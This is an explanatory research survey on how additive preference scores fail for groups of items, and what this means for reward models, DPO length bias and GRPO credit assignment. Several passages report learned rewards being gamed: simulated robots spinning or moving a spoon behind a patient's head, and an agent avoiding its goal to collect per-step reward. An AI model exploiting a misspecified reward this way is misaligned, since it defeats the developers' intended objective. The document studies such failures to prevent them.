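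This is possible because Li and colleagues assigned games to the training and test sets at random, so the same teams appeared in both. The tournament results for players also fit the explanation. When the model already included the players in those games, adding pair terms raised accuracy by less than one percentage point, which is within the sampling error for about 1,900 test games. Real interactions could still matter, since low-rank pair terms for players raised accuracy by about two points in the public games of both titles, and the improvement for heroes in Dota 2 is also too large to be chance. Testing on teams absent from the training data, or including players and heroes in one model, would show how much of the jump from 60% to 81% came from the heroes.

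### Solo work and changes of team

Economists have used two kinds of evidence that sports ratings often lack, from people who also work alone and from people who work with many different partners. Bonhomme studied economists' articles from 1995 to 1999 and measured output by journal quality. When one member of a team replaces another, the change in output measures the difference between them, apart from luck. Single-author articles also settle the level of the scores, since they show what someone produces alone.

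Solo articles and changes of co-author let Bonhomme determine scores under the additive model for 44,852 of the 62,615 authors in the data. But most of these scores would be very imprecise, because many people had published only one or two articles. The main analysis therefore covers about 6,500 authors with at least five articles each.

Even for this group, noise biased the estimates. Before correction, they overstated how much differences between authors contributed to the variance of journal quality, by 33% for solo articles, 69% for pairs and 91% for teams of three. This happened because errors in the estimated scores make them more spread out than the true scores. The uncorrected estimates also understated how much good authors work with other good authors. One reason is that the data determine a pair's combined score more precisely than each co-author's share of it, so an error that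 raises one co-author's score tends to lower the other's.

After correction, differences between authors explained 19% of the variance in the quality of two-author articles, and the tendency of similar authors to work together explained another 17%, leaving more than half unexplained. As in basketball, the scores are informative but predict a single result poorly.

Bonhomme then allowed for interactions by sorting authors into four types and estimating the average quality for each pair of types. The table shows three of the types.

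| Author | Alone | With another of the same type | With the top type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest type | 0.6 | 0.6 | 11.3 |
| Second-lowest type | 0.8 | 0.6 | 4.1 |
| Top type | 14.9 | 23.3 | 23.3 |

The two lowest types of author do about equally well alone but very differently with a top author. The additive model can describe the lowest type quite well. Two mixed pairs, each with one top author and one lowest-type author, produce a total of 22.5, and regrouping the same four people into a top pair and a low pair produces 23.9. For the second-lowest type, the totals are 8.1 and 23.9, so who works with whom matters a great deal.

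Interactions nevertheless explained only about 2% of the variance in two-author articles. An additive model can therefore predict almost as well as one with interactions and still be a poor guide to which people to put together. The estimates for particular combinations are also unreliable. In one version of Bonhomme's model, top authors almost never worked with the lowest type, so there is very little data on that combination.

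### Bobsleigh crews

Women's bobsleigh offers an unusually direct way to separate individual skill from the effect of a pair, because the same athletes compete alone in monobob and together in two-woman sleds. Nishihata and Otani (2026), in *Task-Specific Affinity and Team Assignment*, used official results from seven seasons. They estimated each athlete's skill at the start and during the ride from monobob races, then looked at 63 pairs of drivers and brakemen in 260 two-woman entries. Their model of a crew's performance is

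performance = m(A × driver's skill, brakeman's skill)

where m is a flexible function and A is the pair's affinity, meaning whatever makes the crew faster or slower than its members' solo skills predict. Each part of the race has its own affinity.

A pair's affinity was very similar in the first and second runs of an event, with a correlation of 0.98 for the start and 0.90 for the ride. After allowing for noise, affinity at the start had a correlation of only 0.32 with affinity during the ride (95% confidence interval 0.17 to 0.69). A pair that pushes well together does not necessarily ride well together, so a single interaction score for each pair would lose information.

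The high correlations between runs are weaker evidence of compatibility than they look. Nishihata and Otani use the same solo skill estimates for both runs, so if an athlete's monobob results understate her skill, her crew will seem to have high affinity both times. An athlete who is better in a two-woman sled than alone would also make any crew she joined seem to have high affinity. Her contribution can be separated from the pair's only if she changes partners, and some athletes never did. Romania's two athletes made 35 entries, always with each other. The method also assumes that among drivers of equal skill, those with better brakemen don't have systematically higher or lower affinity. That could be false if coaches save their best brakemen for drivers who work well with them.

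Nishihata and Otani also calculated what would happen if countries with two or three sleds at an event exchanged brakemen between them. In 23 of 32 cases, a different arrangement had a better predicted time. Across all 32, the average predicted gain was 0.74 seconds in total over all the sleds and both runs. Nobody raced the new crews, and choosing the arrangement with the best predicted time favours pairs whose affinity the model has overestimated.

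### Random assignment

In all of these studies, coaches, players or authors chose the teams. Bonhomme points to experiments by Weidmann and Deming that avoid this problem by assigning people to several teams at random. Weidmann and Deming first tested each person's skills individually, then used the scores to predict how each team would perform. Some people's teams consistently did better than predicted.

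Random assignment kept people from joining a team because they privately knew it was about to do well. Working in several teams matters too, since a single good result could be due to luck or to the other members. Weidmann and Deming still measured an additive effect, which is how much a person improves whatever team they join. To find out whether two particular people suit each other, they would have to work many times both in the same team and in different teams.

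### What carries over to reward data

Basketball ratings succeeded with an amount of data that reward modelling rarely has. Watts and colleagues' data for the 2008–09 season contain 26,348 stints and 445 players, so the average player took part in nearly 600 stints. A bridge partnership played about 14 matches. A response in a typical reward-modelling dataset appears in one comparison, which records a choice rather than a points margin, so a reward model depends far more on evidence from similar responses.

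Reward models trained on group comparisons also need a penalty, and it needs to be checked on new combinations. Choosing the held-out comparisons at random can repeat the weakness of the e-sports study, because answers from the same language models appear in both the training and test sets. A reward model could then do well by recognising which language model wrote an answer. Holding out every answer from some of the language models is a harder test and closer to how developers use a reward model on a policy that keeps changing.

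Developers have a large advantage over sports leagues because they can regroup responses at will. Players change through fatigue and practice, but a response stays the same, and it can appear in as many groups as the judges have time to read. Judges can also compare single responses, which provides the kind of evidence that monobob and solo articles provide about people. If scores from single comparisons fail to predict the results for groups, this suggests that the judges' preferences are not additive or that the noise differs between the two tasks.

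Regrouping can reveal pair effects only if some comparisons leave responses out. Suppose a guitar and a strap are worth an extra 1 when they are in the same group, and every comparison divides the same full list of products into two groups. The bonus adds 1 to the first group's lead when both products are in it, subtracts 1 when both are in the second group, and has no effect when they are apart. Adding ½ to each product's own score has the same effect in all three cases. An additive model will therefore fit perfectly, however many judgments the developer collects. If some comparisons include the guitar without the strap, the two explanations make different predictions, because the bonus disappears while the guitar keeps its extra ½. Unfortunately, the balanced designs that estimate additive scores most precisely put every item in every comparison.

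Measuring pair effects also takes many more comparisons than measuring additive scores, even when researchers can choose the groups freely. Eight responses can form 28 groups of two, and each group may have its own score. Determining those scores, up to a constant, takes at least 27 comparisons, while additive scores need only seven. With 100 responses, the numbers are 4,949 and 99.

A low-rank model reduces this problem, and a neural network could calculate each response's list of numbers from its text. But the version that Li and colleagues used has the wrong sign for the most obvious interaction between responses, which is repetition. Two near-identical answers would have near-identical lists, and the dot product of a list with itself is a sum of squares, which can't be negative. The model would therefore give a set a bonus for containing both answers. A developer who wants to represent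 a dislike of repetition could subtract the dot product instead.

Interactions among teammates and among responses also have different causes. Teammates change how one another play, whereas the text of a response is the same in every group. Any interaction between responses comes from overlap in their texts or from the way a judge reads them together. Developers therefore can't use pair effects among athletes to estimate how large the effects will be among responses, and will have to measure those directly.

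## What goes wrong in the learned reward when the assumptions fail?

When every comparison divides the same items into two groups, a bonus for a pair looks exactly like higher scores for its two members. An additive fit recovered the scores of responses a, b, c and d exactly when there was no bonus, but a bonus can reverse a ranking among them. Suppose b and c are worth an extra 1.0 together, perhaps because b explains a method and c works through an example of it. The log-odds of ab over cd and of ac over bd stay at 1.6 and 0.8, because b and c are on opposite sides. The log-odds of ad over bc fall from 0 to −1.0, because bc gets the bonus.

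| Response | True score on its own | Additive fit to the three comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0.60 | 0.35 |
| b | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| c | −0.20 | 0.05 |
| d | −0.60 | −0.85 |

The fit adds half of the bonus to b's score and half to c's, then lowers all four scores by a quarter of the bonus to keep their sum at zero. This puts b above a, although a is better alone. Any bonus above 0.8, twice the true gap between a and b, would do the same.

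Some set of scores will fit these three comparisons exactly whatever the judges do, so the fitted scores' exact match to all three results is not evidence of additivity. More votes on the same comparisons would make the scores more precise but would not correct them.

Comparing a with b exposes the error. Judges prefer a 60% of the time, but the fitted scores predict 48%, and about 170 independent votes would distinguish those rates with 90% power. Comparing b with c would not reveal the error, because the fit raised both scores equally, and the same problem applies to comparing a with d. The predicted log-odds are wrong by 0.5 for the other four pairs of single responses, including a and b.

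A policy that writes one response at a time never receives the bonus, but it still trains on the inflated score for b. The table shows the best policy under a KL penalty of weight β when the reference model produces each response 25% of the time.

| Scores used | β | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 0.5 | 57% | 26% | 12% | 5% |
| Fitted | 0.5 | 35% | 43% | 19% | 3% |
| True | 0.1 | 98% | 2% | 0% | 0% |
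| Fitted | 0.1 | 27% | 72% | 1% | 0% |

The error multiplies the odds of b against a by exp(0.5/β), which is 2.7 when β is 0.5 and 148 when β is 0.1. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) models this amplification with a learned reward αq + (1 − α)s, where q is the true probability that a response is acceptable and s is a spurious feature. Training harder on the reward increases the influence of both q and s. In one of the paper's examples, RLHF lowers the true acceptance rate even though the reward looked predictive in training.

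The claim that real reward models credit single responses with combination bonuses is an inference from this arithmetic. The e-sports results suggest that pair effects can be large, but team identity may explain part of those effects, and the results are about players rather than responses.

### What training recovers when the model is false

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove what Bradley–Terry training converges to, whether or not the model is true. Apart from a constant, the average training loss is proportional to

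average over comparisons of KL(true win rate from predicted win rate)

where each comparison counts in proportion to how often it appears in the data. With enough data, training therefore finds the closest available model. The proof allows any family of score functions, so the options can be whole groups and the family can be sums of item scores. In the four-response example, the closest additive model has a distance of zero. But the guarantee covers only comparisons that occur in the data, and a against b isn't one of them.

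Pukdee and colleagues checked the result on 16 synthetic items. They altered a set of win rates so that no scores could reproduce them, while keeping the closest scores the same, and trained small neural networks on samples from both the original and the altered win rates.

| Comparisons | Score error, model true | Score error, model false | Win-rate error, model true | Win-rate error, model false |
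|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 6.9 points | 10.2 points |
| 8,192 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 4.3 points | 8.1 points |
| 131,072 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 2.8 points | 6.6 points |

The networks approached the closest scores about equally well whether the model was true or false. Their predicted win rates were still much less accurate when it was false, and more data can't remove the error caused by the false model.

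The ranking can depend on which comparisons a developer collects, because frequent comparisons get more weight. In Xing's example, where uneven attention puts B above A, judges compare all three pairs equally often. When the log-odds are small, the fit is approximately a weighted least-squares fit. Under that approximation, even if no judge's preferences changed, A would return to first place once judges compared A with B more than twice as often as they compared each of the other pairs.

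### Weak answers in strong company

When the labels depend only on which model wrote each set, the data contain no evidence of how a weak answer does when it is grouped with different answers. The same theory shows what a reward model learns from such labels.

Pukdee and colleagues prove that the Bradley–Terry model holds exactly if, for each prompt, the winner and the loser come from two separate distributions and are drawn independently. The score is then

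r(y) = log[probability of y as a winner / probability of y as a loser]

The data that Wang and colleagues built from a 70-billion- and an 8-billion-parameter model meet this condition. Each model answered independently, so the log-ratio for a whole set is the sum of the log-ratios for its answers. Additivity therefore holds perfectly, but an answer's score measures how much more likely the larger model was to write it, which isn't the same as how good it is. (mDPO averages instead of adding, which rescales these scores without changing their order.)

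In the earlier example, bullet points appear in 70% of the larger model's answers and 30% of the smaller model's. If the answers don't otherwise differ, an answer with bullet points scores log(0.7/0.3), or 0.85, and one without scores −0.85. If quality also affects the log-ratio, a bulleted answer can still outscore a better plain one if the quality difference adds less than 1.69.

This derivation assumes unlimited data and a reward model flexible enough to learn the log-ratio. Wang and colleagues found that training on these labels worked less well than training on GPT-4o's labels, which is consistent with the derivation, but they didn't measure the scores of weak answers in winning sets.

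Developers sometimes make a losing example by corrupting the winner, as with the shopping baskets in RecoAtlas. This makes the winner and loser dependent, and Pukdee and colleagues treat strong dependence between them as a sign that the Bradley–Terry model may be wrong for the data.

### Larger groups and longer answers

Judges may prefer a larger group because it looks more thorough. If each extra item adds 0.5 to a group's log-odds regardless of its content, an additive fit adds 0.5 to every item's score. An item whose true value is −0.3 then scores 0.2, and a policy that controls the size of its sets is rewarded for including it. This is an inference for sets of responses, but there is experimental evidence of related problems with trajectories and with the tokens of a single answer.

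When the comparisons are between trajectories, the learned reward can include a bonus for every step even if nobody prefers long clips, because comparisons between clips of equal length don't determine the constant added to each step's reward. In Knox and colleagues' example, an agent loses 1 point per step until it reaches a goal. If the learned reward is 2 points too high for every step, the agent earns 1 point per step and does best by never reaching the goal. In their grid worlds where episodes could end early, the summed-reward model performed catastrophically without a correction, with both human and synthetic preferences.

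In DPO, an answer's score is a sum over its tokens, because the probability of the answer is the product of its token probabilities. Suppose β is 0.1 and the average log-ratio per token is 0.02 in two answers, one with 400 tokens and one with 200. Their scores are 0.8 and 0.4, and length accounts for the entire gap. (If the average log-ratio is negative, the longer answer scores lower instead.)

Lu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence*, tested how much this matters. They took two sets of 27,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. The preferred answer was longer in one set and shorter in the other. They trained the same 13-billion-parameter model with ordinary DPO and with a version called SamPO, which randomly samples equal numbers of tokens from the two answers before adding up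 the log-ratios. The table shows average scores on five benchmarks. The model scored 49.7 before this training.

| Training pairs | DPO | SamPO |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred answer longer | 51.0 | 50.8 |
| Preferred answer shorter | 40.6 | 49.7 |
| All pairs | 52.0 | 52.8 |

When the preferred answers were the shorter ones, DPO made the model much worse than it was before training. SamPO avoided this collapse on the same pairs, which suggests that DPO's summing over tokens caused it. But SamPO didn't improve on the starting model either.

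Summing explains only part of the tendency towards long answers. In a larger comparison, ordinary DPO lengthened the model's average answer from 262 to 372 tokens, and SamPO lengthened it to 339. Much of the remaining increase probably comes from the data, where preferred answers are usually longer. DPO didn't lengthen the answers of a Llama 3 model that had already been through extensive preference training.

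Averaging over tokens is a simpler remedy. *Limite 1B* (2026), a report on training a small language model, uses it to put answers of different lengths on the same scale. But correcting for length can also make answers too short. SimPO scores an answer by the average log-probability of its tokens, and in one of Lu and colleagues' tests its answers, one of which was just "Sure!", averaged 15 tokens.

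Separate reward models can also have a length bias, with some favouring longer answers and others shorter ones. In *One Bias After Another* (2026), an older reward model picked the correct solution to school maths problems 84% of the time when that solution was verbose and 50% when it was concise. A newer one, Skywork-Qwen-8B, picked it 71% of the time when it was verbose and 85% when it was concise. A developer who assumes that every reward model favours length, and corrects for that, could therefore make the bias worse.

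Correcting length bias can create another problem. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) subtracted a penalty for each token from a reward model's score and used the adjusted score to train a 3-billion-parameter model. Its answers became shorter, as intended, but they also expressed too much confidence and were less accurate on open-ended trivia questions, though multiple-choice accuracy didn't change. Training without the penalty left confidence and accuracy at their starting levels, so the penalty was responsible.

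### When training changes the mix

The best-fitting scores also depend on which items usually appear together. In the dinner example, the wild mushroom risotto beats the soup 70% of the time when tacos are the other dish and 30% of the time when another risotto is. If tacos are the other dish in 80% of comparisons, the wild mushroom risotto beats the soup 62% of the time overall, and its fitted score is 0.49 higher than the soup's. If tacos are the other dish in 20% of comparisons, its fitted score is 0.49 lower.

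A policy trained on the first set of scores will suggest risotto more often. More of its sets will then contain two risottos. The soup is the better choice in those sets, but the reward model still scores the risotto higher. This feedback effect is an inference for sets of outputs, but experiments with simulated robots show more generally how badly a reward can fail once training moves a policy away from the data.

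In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained reward models on 52,326 trajectory comparisons for each of three tasks. The models scored a trajectory by summing the rewards of its steps. The researchers then trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true reward.

| Task | Reward model's test accuracy | Success, learned reward | Success, true reward |
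|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 97% | 10% | 83% |
| Feed a patient | 98% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratch an itch | 93% | 1% | 97% |

In all three tasks, the learned reward gave the worse policy the higher score, so the fault was in the reward, not in the search for a good policy. The reaching robot folded its arm and spun, because fast movement was slightly correlated with reward in the training data. The feeding robot moved the spoon behind the patient's head. Most training trajectories had approached from the front, and the reward model had learned to give higher scores for a smaller signed difference between spoon and mouth, which kept falling after the spoon passed the mouth.

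A program generated the preferences from the true step rewards, so the sum was the right group score and additivity didn't cause these failures. The experiments show that high accuracy on held-out comparisons is weak evidence that a reward is safe to optimise. Adding noise to the preferences sometimes left test accuracy just as high while the policy became far worse.

The scratching task does involve an interaction, but it is between features within a step rather than between steps. A successful scratch requires contact with the target, enough movement since the last contact and limited force, all at the same time. The reward model's input contained enough information to learn this, but the model failed to do so even with more data and a larger network. Performance improved greatly when Tien and colleagues added a single feature indicating whether the robot had scratched. Missing information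 had a similar effect in the feeding task. When the reward model's input left out the food, success fell from 97% to 4% because the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. A policy with the same limited inputs succeeded 99% of the time when trained on the true reward.

The evidence from language data is milder. Pukdee and colleagues trained reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets and tested them all on UltraFeedback prompts. The model trained on UltraFeedback was right 82% of the time, compared with 78% for the model trained on a dataset called SHP and 74–75% for the models trained on two datasets that emphasise safety. Those last two models separated responses by wider margins than the SHP model did, but their training comparisons were less informative about the differences that mattered in the test.

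### The case for additive scores

With few votes, an additive model's bias can matter less than noise. In the four-response example, the bonus shifts the estimated gap between a and b by 0.5. With ten votes on each comparison, the standard error of that gap is also about 0.5, so correcting the bias would hardly make the ranking more reliable. With 1,000 votes on each, the standard error falls to about 0.05, and the bias is ten times as large. Estimating extra terms for pairs would also take many more comparisons, and in several of the studies of real teams these terms added little to predictive accuracy.

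A wrong additive model can even lead to the right behaviour. In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) consider people who judge clips by regret when the developer assumes they judge by total reward. The fitted score for each step is then zero for the best available action and negative for any other. An agent that treats these scores as rewards gets the highest possible total, zero, by always taking the best action. Its optimal policies are therefore the same as under the true reward, and in simulations it learned them faster.

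The data still don't determine the constant, which weakens this defence. If the learned scores make some loop of steps worth more than zero, the agent can circle forever. If every loop is worth less than zero, the agent will end the episode even when it should continue. Knox and colleagues compared this use of the scores with taking the highest-scoring action in each state, across 1,080 runs in small grid worlds. The two approaches performed differently in only 75 runs, and the value of the best loop correctly predicted which would do better in 73 of them. The constant moved closer to its correct value when the training clips included zero-reward steps after the end of an episode. Knox and colleagues conclude that the wrong assumption is not ruinous on average but often introduces an arbitrary bias for or against ending an episode.

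### Testing the assumption

Comparisons between single items are the most direct test. Judges may be noisier when they read groups, which would change all the gaps by roughly the same factor. Noise is a much less likely explanation for a change in the order of the items, such as item *a* moving back above item *b*.

If single-item comparisons aren't practical, a developer can hold out all votes on particular combinations. Fitting ab–cd, ac–bd and a–b recovers the four true scores, because b and c never appear in the same group. Those scores predict an even split for ad–bc, but judges choose bc 73% of the time. Holding out random votes would not reveal the problem, since votes on ad–bc would appear in both the training and test data.

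The developer can then add an interaction term. If J is the bonus for putting b and c together, the log-odds that ac beats bd and the log-odds that ad beats bc add up to twice a's lead over b, minus J. The results give 0.8 − 1.0 = 2 × 0.4 − J, so J is 1.0. But a penalty of 1.0 for putting a and d together would fit all four results equally well. Comparing ab with bc would distinguish the two explanations, because ab should win 45% of the time if b and c have a bonus and 69% if a and d have a penalty.

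With many items, the terms need more structure. *An Interpretable Determinantal Choice Model for Subset Selection* (2023) uses a group score that amounts to a sum with corrections. For two items with similarity s, it is

R = v₁ + v₂ + log(1 − s²)

Unlike the low-rank model from the e-sports study, this model penalises repetition. Its correction is −0.29 when the similarity is 0.5 and −1.66 when it is 0.9. Because the correction is never positive, this model can't represent the bonus for b and c. If adding the terms doesn't improve predictions for held-out combinations, the simpler additive model is the better choice.

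Checking the fit separately for each group size can reveal a preference for larger groups. If larger groups win more often than the summed scores predict, the model needs a separate term for size. If the estimated gaps between items shrink as groups grow but the items stay in the same order, noise from individual items is a more likely explanation than an interaction.

None of these tests detects a bias that affects an item the same way in every comparison. Xing shows that if judges favour a familiar format by the same amount each time, Bradley–Terry scores can fit their choices perfectly and still include that preference in the reward. Detecting this bias requires comparisons that vary the format and keep the content the same. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) takes a related approach, choosing tied pairs for training by how much they reduce the model's reliance on irrelevant features.

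A developer also needs to repeat the tests after training. Lamparth and colleagues prove that a developer cannot tell from any score calculated on a fixed test distribution whether a correction removed a bias, moved it to another feature or went too far, even if the true reward is known. They recommend optimising against the corrected reward from at least two starting policies, then measuring changes in length, confidence and sycophancy as well as correctness. For group comparisons, that means collecting new judgments of sets that the trained policy produces, and comparisons of single responses from those sets.

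## If the group reward is kept whole, how is credit given to each response?

A reward model can score a set of responses jointly instead of adding up their individual scores. Training a policy on that joint score still requires a rule for crediting each response, because the policy produces responses one at a time.

### One score for the whole bundle

RecoAtlas, the shopping test bed, has a reward model of this kind. Aouali and colleagues first fine-tune a 4-billion-parameter language model on shopping requests and the real baskets that match them. They then freeze the language model and train a single linear layer on top of it:

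s(q, B) = w · h(q, B)

Here h is the language model's internal representation of the request q followed by the product titles in bundle B, and w is the new layer's list of weights. Training adjusts w so that real baskets score higher than corrupted or mismatched ones.

The score has no separate parts for relevance, variety or how well the products work together. The same low score could mean that the bundle contains two near-identical guitars or that it answers the wrong request.

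The score can also depend on the order of the products, because the language model processes their titles as a sequence. A bundle of seven products has 5,040 orders, and a policy could learn to use whichever one scores best. Averaging the score over several random orders would reduce this problem but take more computation.

Aouali and colleagues used the joint score to train an 8-billion-parameter shopping agent. On clothing, the agent's recovery of products in shoppers' real baskets rose from 1.11% to 1.95%. Rewarding the agent directly for recovered products raised recovery to only 1.30%, perhaps because exact matches were so rare. On musical instruments, where matches were more common, recovery rose from 6.07% to 9.00% with the joint score and to 10.40% with the direct reward. These figures come from one random seed, so the smaller differences may not be reliable.

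### Why credit is still a problem

Policy-gradient algorithms such as GRPO give each response y a number called its advantage, A, and change the model's weights in the direction A · ∇log π(y). This makes the response more likely if A is positive and less likely if A is negative. A joint reward is a single number for the whole set of responses, but the algorithm requires an advantage for each one.

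The RecoAtlas agent writes the whole bundle in a single response, and GRPO compares four such responses to the same request. Each bundle's reward depends only on that bundle, so the comparison is sound. But GRPO reinforces every product in a good bundle equally, including any that made the bundle worse.

If the set consists of separate responses to one prompt, giving each response the set's score doesn't work with GRPO. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward, so when all the rewards are equal, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing.

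Developers often give each response its own reward, which also depends on the other responses, such as its quality plus a bonus for differing from them. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (Gao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) proves that subtracting the group mean from these rewards changes what the model learns.

### What subtracting the group mean does

Suppose the policy independently draws K responses to a prompt, and response k receives reward r(k). The developer wants to maximise J, the expected mean reward of the group. A response y affects J in two ways:

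own(y) = the expected reward of y itself

ext(y) = the expected total reward of the other K − 1 responses, given that y is in the group

The responses are independent, so the gradient of the log-probability of the whole group is the sum of the gradients for its members. That gives

∇J = (1/K) Σ E[(r(1) + … + r(K)) · ∇log π(y(k))]

where the sum runs over the K responses. Holding response k fixed and averaging over the others turns the total reward into own + ext. The K terms are equal, so

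∇J = E[(own(y) + ext(y)) · ∇log π(y)]

The correct gradient therefore gives a response's effect on the others a weight of +1. GRPO's advantage, without the usual division by the standard deviation, is

A(k) = r(k) − group mean = [(K − 1)/K] · [r(k) − (sum of the other rewards)/(K − 1)]

Averaging over the other responses in the same way gives an expected update proportional to

E[(own(y) − ext(y)/(K − 1)) · ∇log π(y)]

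GRPO therefore weights a response's effect on the other responses' rewards by −1/(K − 1), which has the wrong sign. It penalises a response for raising those rewards and favours one that lowers them.

With ordinary rewards, where each reward depends only on its own response, ext is the same for every y. It drops out of the expected update because ∇log π(y) averages to zero, so subtracting the mean reduces noise without changing that update.

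With two responses, a diversity bonus cancels out of the advantage. If r(1) = f(1) + λd and r(2) = f(2) + λd, where f is quality and d is the distance between the responses, then the advantage of response 1 is (r(1) − r(2))/2 = (f(1) − f(2))/2, however large λ is. Dividing by the standard deviation doesn't help, since it leaves only the sign of the difference in quality.

Multiplying quality by the bonus can make things worse. With a reward of f(1 + λd), the advantage of response 1 is ½(f(1) − f(2))(1 + λd). If the qualities are 0.9 and 0.7 and λ is 2, the better response has an advantage of 0.1 when the two responses have identical content and 0.3 when they are as different as possible. GRPO therefore pushes hardest towards the better response when the two differ most, and those are the pairs that the bonus should protect.

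Larger groups help only partly. When a pair shares a bonus equally, the bonus contributes as much to ext as to own, so its correct weight is 2. With K responses, GRPO gives it a weight of 1 − 1/(K − 1). This is a third of the correct weight with four responses, three-sevenths with eight, and always less than half. A developer can compensate by multiplying λ by 3 with four responses or by 7/3 with eight, but no multiplier works with two responses because the weight is 0.

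When quality multiplies distance, no multiplier λ is exactly right for any group size, but the practical loss can still be small. In Gao and colleagues' exact calculations for small problems of this type, GRPO with the best λ they tried achieved 11% of the attainable group reward with two responses, 89% with four and 96% with eight.

### Crediting what each response adds

Gao and colleagues' correction, Team-GRPO, credits each response with its marginal contribution, which is the change in the group's reward when that response is removed. If R is the total reward of a group, the advantage is

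A(k) = R(whole group) − [K/(K − 1)] · R(group without response k)

This equals K times the amount by which response k raises the mean reward. The second term doesn't depend on response k, so it contributes nothing to the expected update. The first term gives the correct gradient of J, up to a constant factor.

The earlier request for dinner ideas now gets three suggestions. The mushroom risotto and the wild mushroom risotto each have quality 0.6, and the soup has 0.4. Each suggestion also gets a bonus of 0.2 times the share of the other two that are a different kind of dish. The risottos therefore receive 0.7 each and the soup 0.6, for a mean of 0.67. GRPO gives each risotto an advantage of 0.03 and the soup −0.07, which makes the soup less likely.

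The mean would be 0.6 without the soup and 0.7 without one of the risottos. Team-GRPO therefore gives the soup an advantage of 0.2 and each risotto −0.1, so the model learns to suggest the soup more often.

With only two responses, removing one leaves no pair to measure the distance between. Team-GRPO then replaces the missing term with an estimate based on the remaining response and the rest of the training batch. Rewards built from pairwise distances need no extra model calls, since the algorithm has already calculated the distances. A reward model that scores whole sets must be run K more times, once with each response left out.

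Another way to assign credit is to average scores over many overlapping sets. *Poly-EPO* (Orney, Hamid and colleagues, 2026) draws a pool of responses and forms smaller sets from it. A response's credit is the average score of the sets that contain it, minus the average score of all the sets. A set's score is its average correctness multiplied by the diversity of its reasoning strategies, so a wrong answer that tries a new strategy can still receive positive credit.

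Orney and colleagues rule out leave-one-out baselines because they want all members of a set to share the same signal. This isn't necessary, since Gao and colleagues prove that both methods have the same expected update. However, the pool in Poly-EPO must be larger than the sets, so the method can't score pairs when the policy draws only two responses.

*SetPO* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies the leave-one-out idea to diversity alone. It measures how much each response contributes to the group's diversity and adds a multiple of that amount to the response's ordinary GRPO advantage. A 7-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 52.8% accuracy on six maths benchmarks, compared with 47.2% with GRPO.

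### Tests on surveys and open-ended prompts

Gao and colleagues first checked their theory on a 9-billion-parameter model. The model chose among four options worth 1, 0.5, 0.2 and 0, with a bonus when responses differed. With two responses per prompt, GRPO put all the probability on the best option even when λ was 5. With λ at 1, Team-GRPO gave the options probabilities of about 54%, 29%, 14% and 4%, almost exactly as the theory predicted.

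They then used GlobalOpinionQA, a dataset of survey questions with answers from people in different countries. The model had to answer as a random adult from a given country, so that its answers would reproduce the national distribution. The reward for an answer was twice the share of people who gave it, minus the fraction of the other responses in the group that matched it.

With two responses, both get the same penalty for matching, so it cancels in GRPO. That leaves a reward for popularity, which is highest for the majority answer. The table shows the squared error on 510 new questions after 200 training steps. The untrained model's error was 0.20.

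| Responses per question | GRPO | Team-GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.49 | 0.08 |
| 4 | 0.18 | 0.07 |
| 8 | 0.18 | 0.08 |

GRPO with two responses did much worse than the untrained model. On 97% of the test items, at least 90% of its answers were the same. Larger groups prevented most of that collapse, but the error was still only slightly below the untrained model's. Poly-EPO scored 0.08 with four responses and 0.07 with eight, about the same as Team-GRPO.

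The other main test was NoveltyBench, which samples ten answers to each open-ended prompt. Its utility score sums the quality of the answers that differ from earlier ones, with later answers counting for less. For this test, the training reward multiplied quality by distance.

| Model | Utility | Distinct answers out of 10 | Quality of first answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 4.01 | 4.33 | 7.58 |
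| GRPO, 2 responses | 3.44 | 2.65 | 9.04 |
| Team-GRPO, 2 responses | 4.61 | 4.56 | 8.51 |
| GRPO, 8 responses | 4.12 | 3.51 | 9.07 |
| Team-GRPO, 8 responses | 4.68 | 4.55 | 8.70 |

Team-GRPO improved utility over GRPO by 1.16 with two responses (95% confidence interval 0.52 to 1.80) and by 0.56 with eight (0.32 to 0.81). The model used for the quality reward and the benchmark's scorer come from the same family, which could have inflated these gains. When Claude Sonnet 5.5 judged the answers instead, the gains were 0.61 with two responses and 0.26 with eight.

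Team-GRPO mostly preserved the model's existing variety and added little. GRPO's first answers were better, so a developer who shows users only one answer may prefer GRPO. Gao and colleagues trained without a KL penalty, which normally limits collapse onto one answer, so the gap between the methods could be smaller with one. However, Team-GRPO still had higher utility when they compared models at the same KL divergence from the original.

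### Dividing the reward with Shapley values

Marginal contributions don't usually add up to the set's reward. If the reward equals the value of the set's best item and two items tie for best, removing either one leaves the reward unchanged, so neither receives credit.

The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, divides the whole reward among the responses. A response's Shapley value is the average increase in the group's reward when that response is added, taken over all possible orders of adding the responses one at a time. It is the only rule with these four properties: the credits add up to the group's reward, identical responses receive equal credit, a response that never changes the reward receives nothing, and the credit for a sum of two rewards is the sum of the separate credits.

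Ai, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *ShapE-GRPO*, use Shapley values when a model lists several suggestions in one response and the user picks the best. For suggestions worth 5, 4 and 3, the three rules give:

| Credit rule | Worth 5 | Worth 4 | Worth 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full set reward for each | 5 | 5 | 5 | 15 |
| Marginal contribution | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Shapley value | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 5 |

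Ai and colleagues multiply the Shapley values by the number of suggestions to keep the rewards on their usual scale. Rewarding suggestions this way, instead of giving each one the full reward, raised the share of coding problems with a working solution from 46.5% to 51.0%, and the average rating of film recommendations from 3.71 to 4.14 out of 5. Rewarding only the best suggestion did worse than both methods. Ai and colleagues didn't test marginal contributions.

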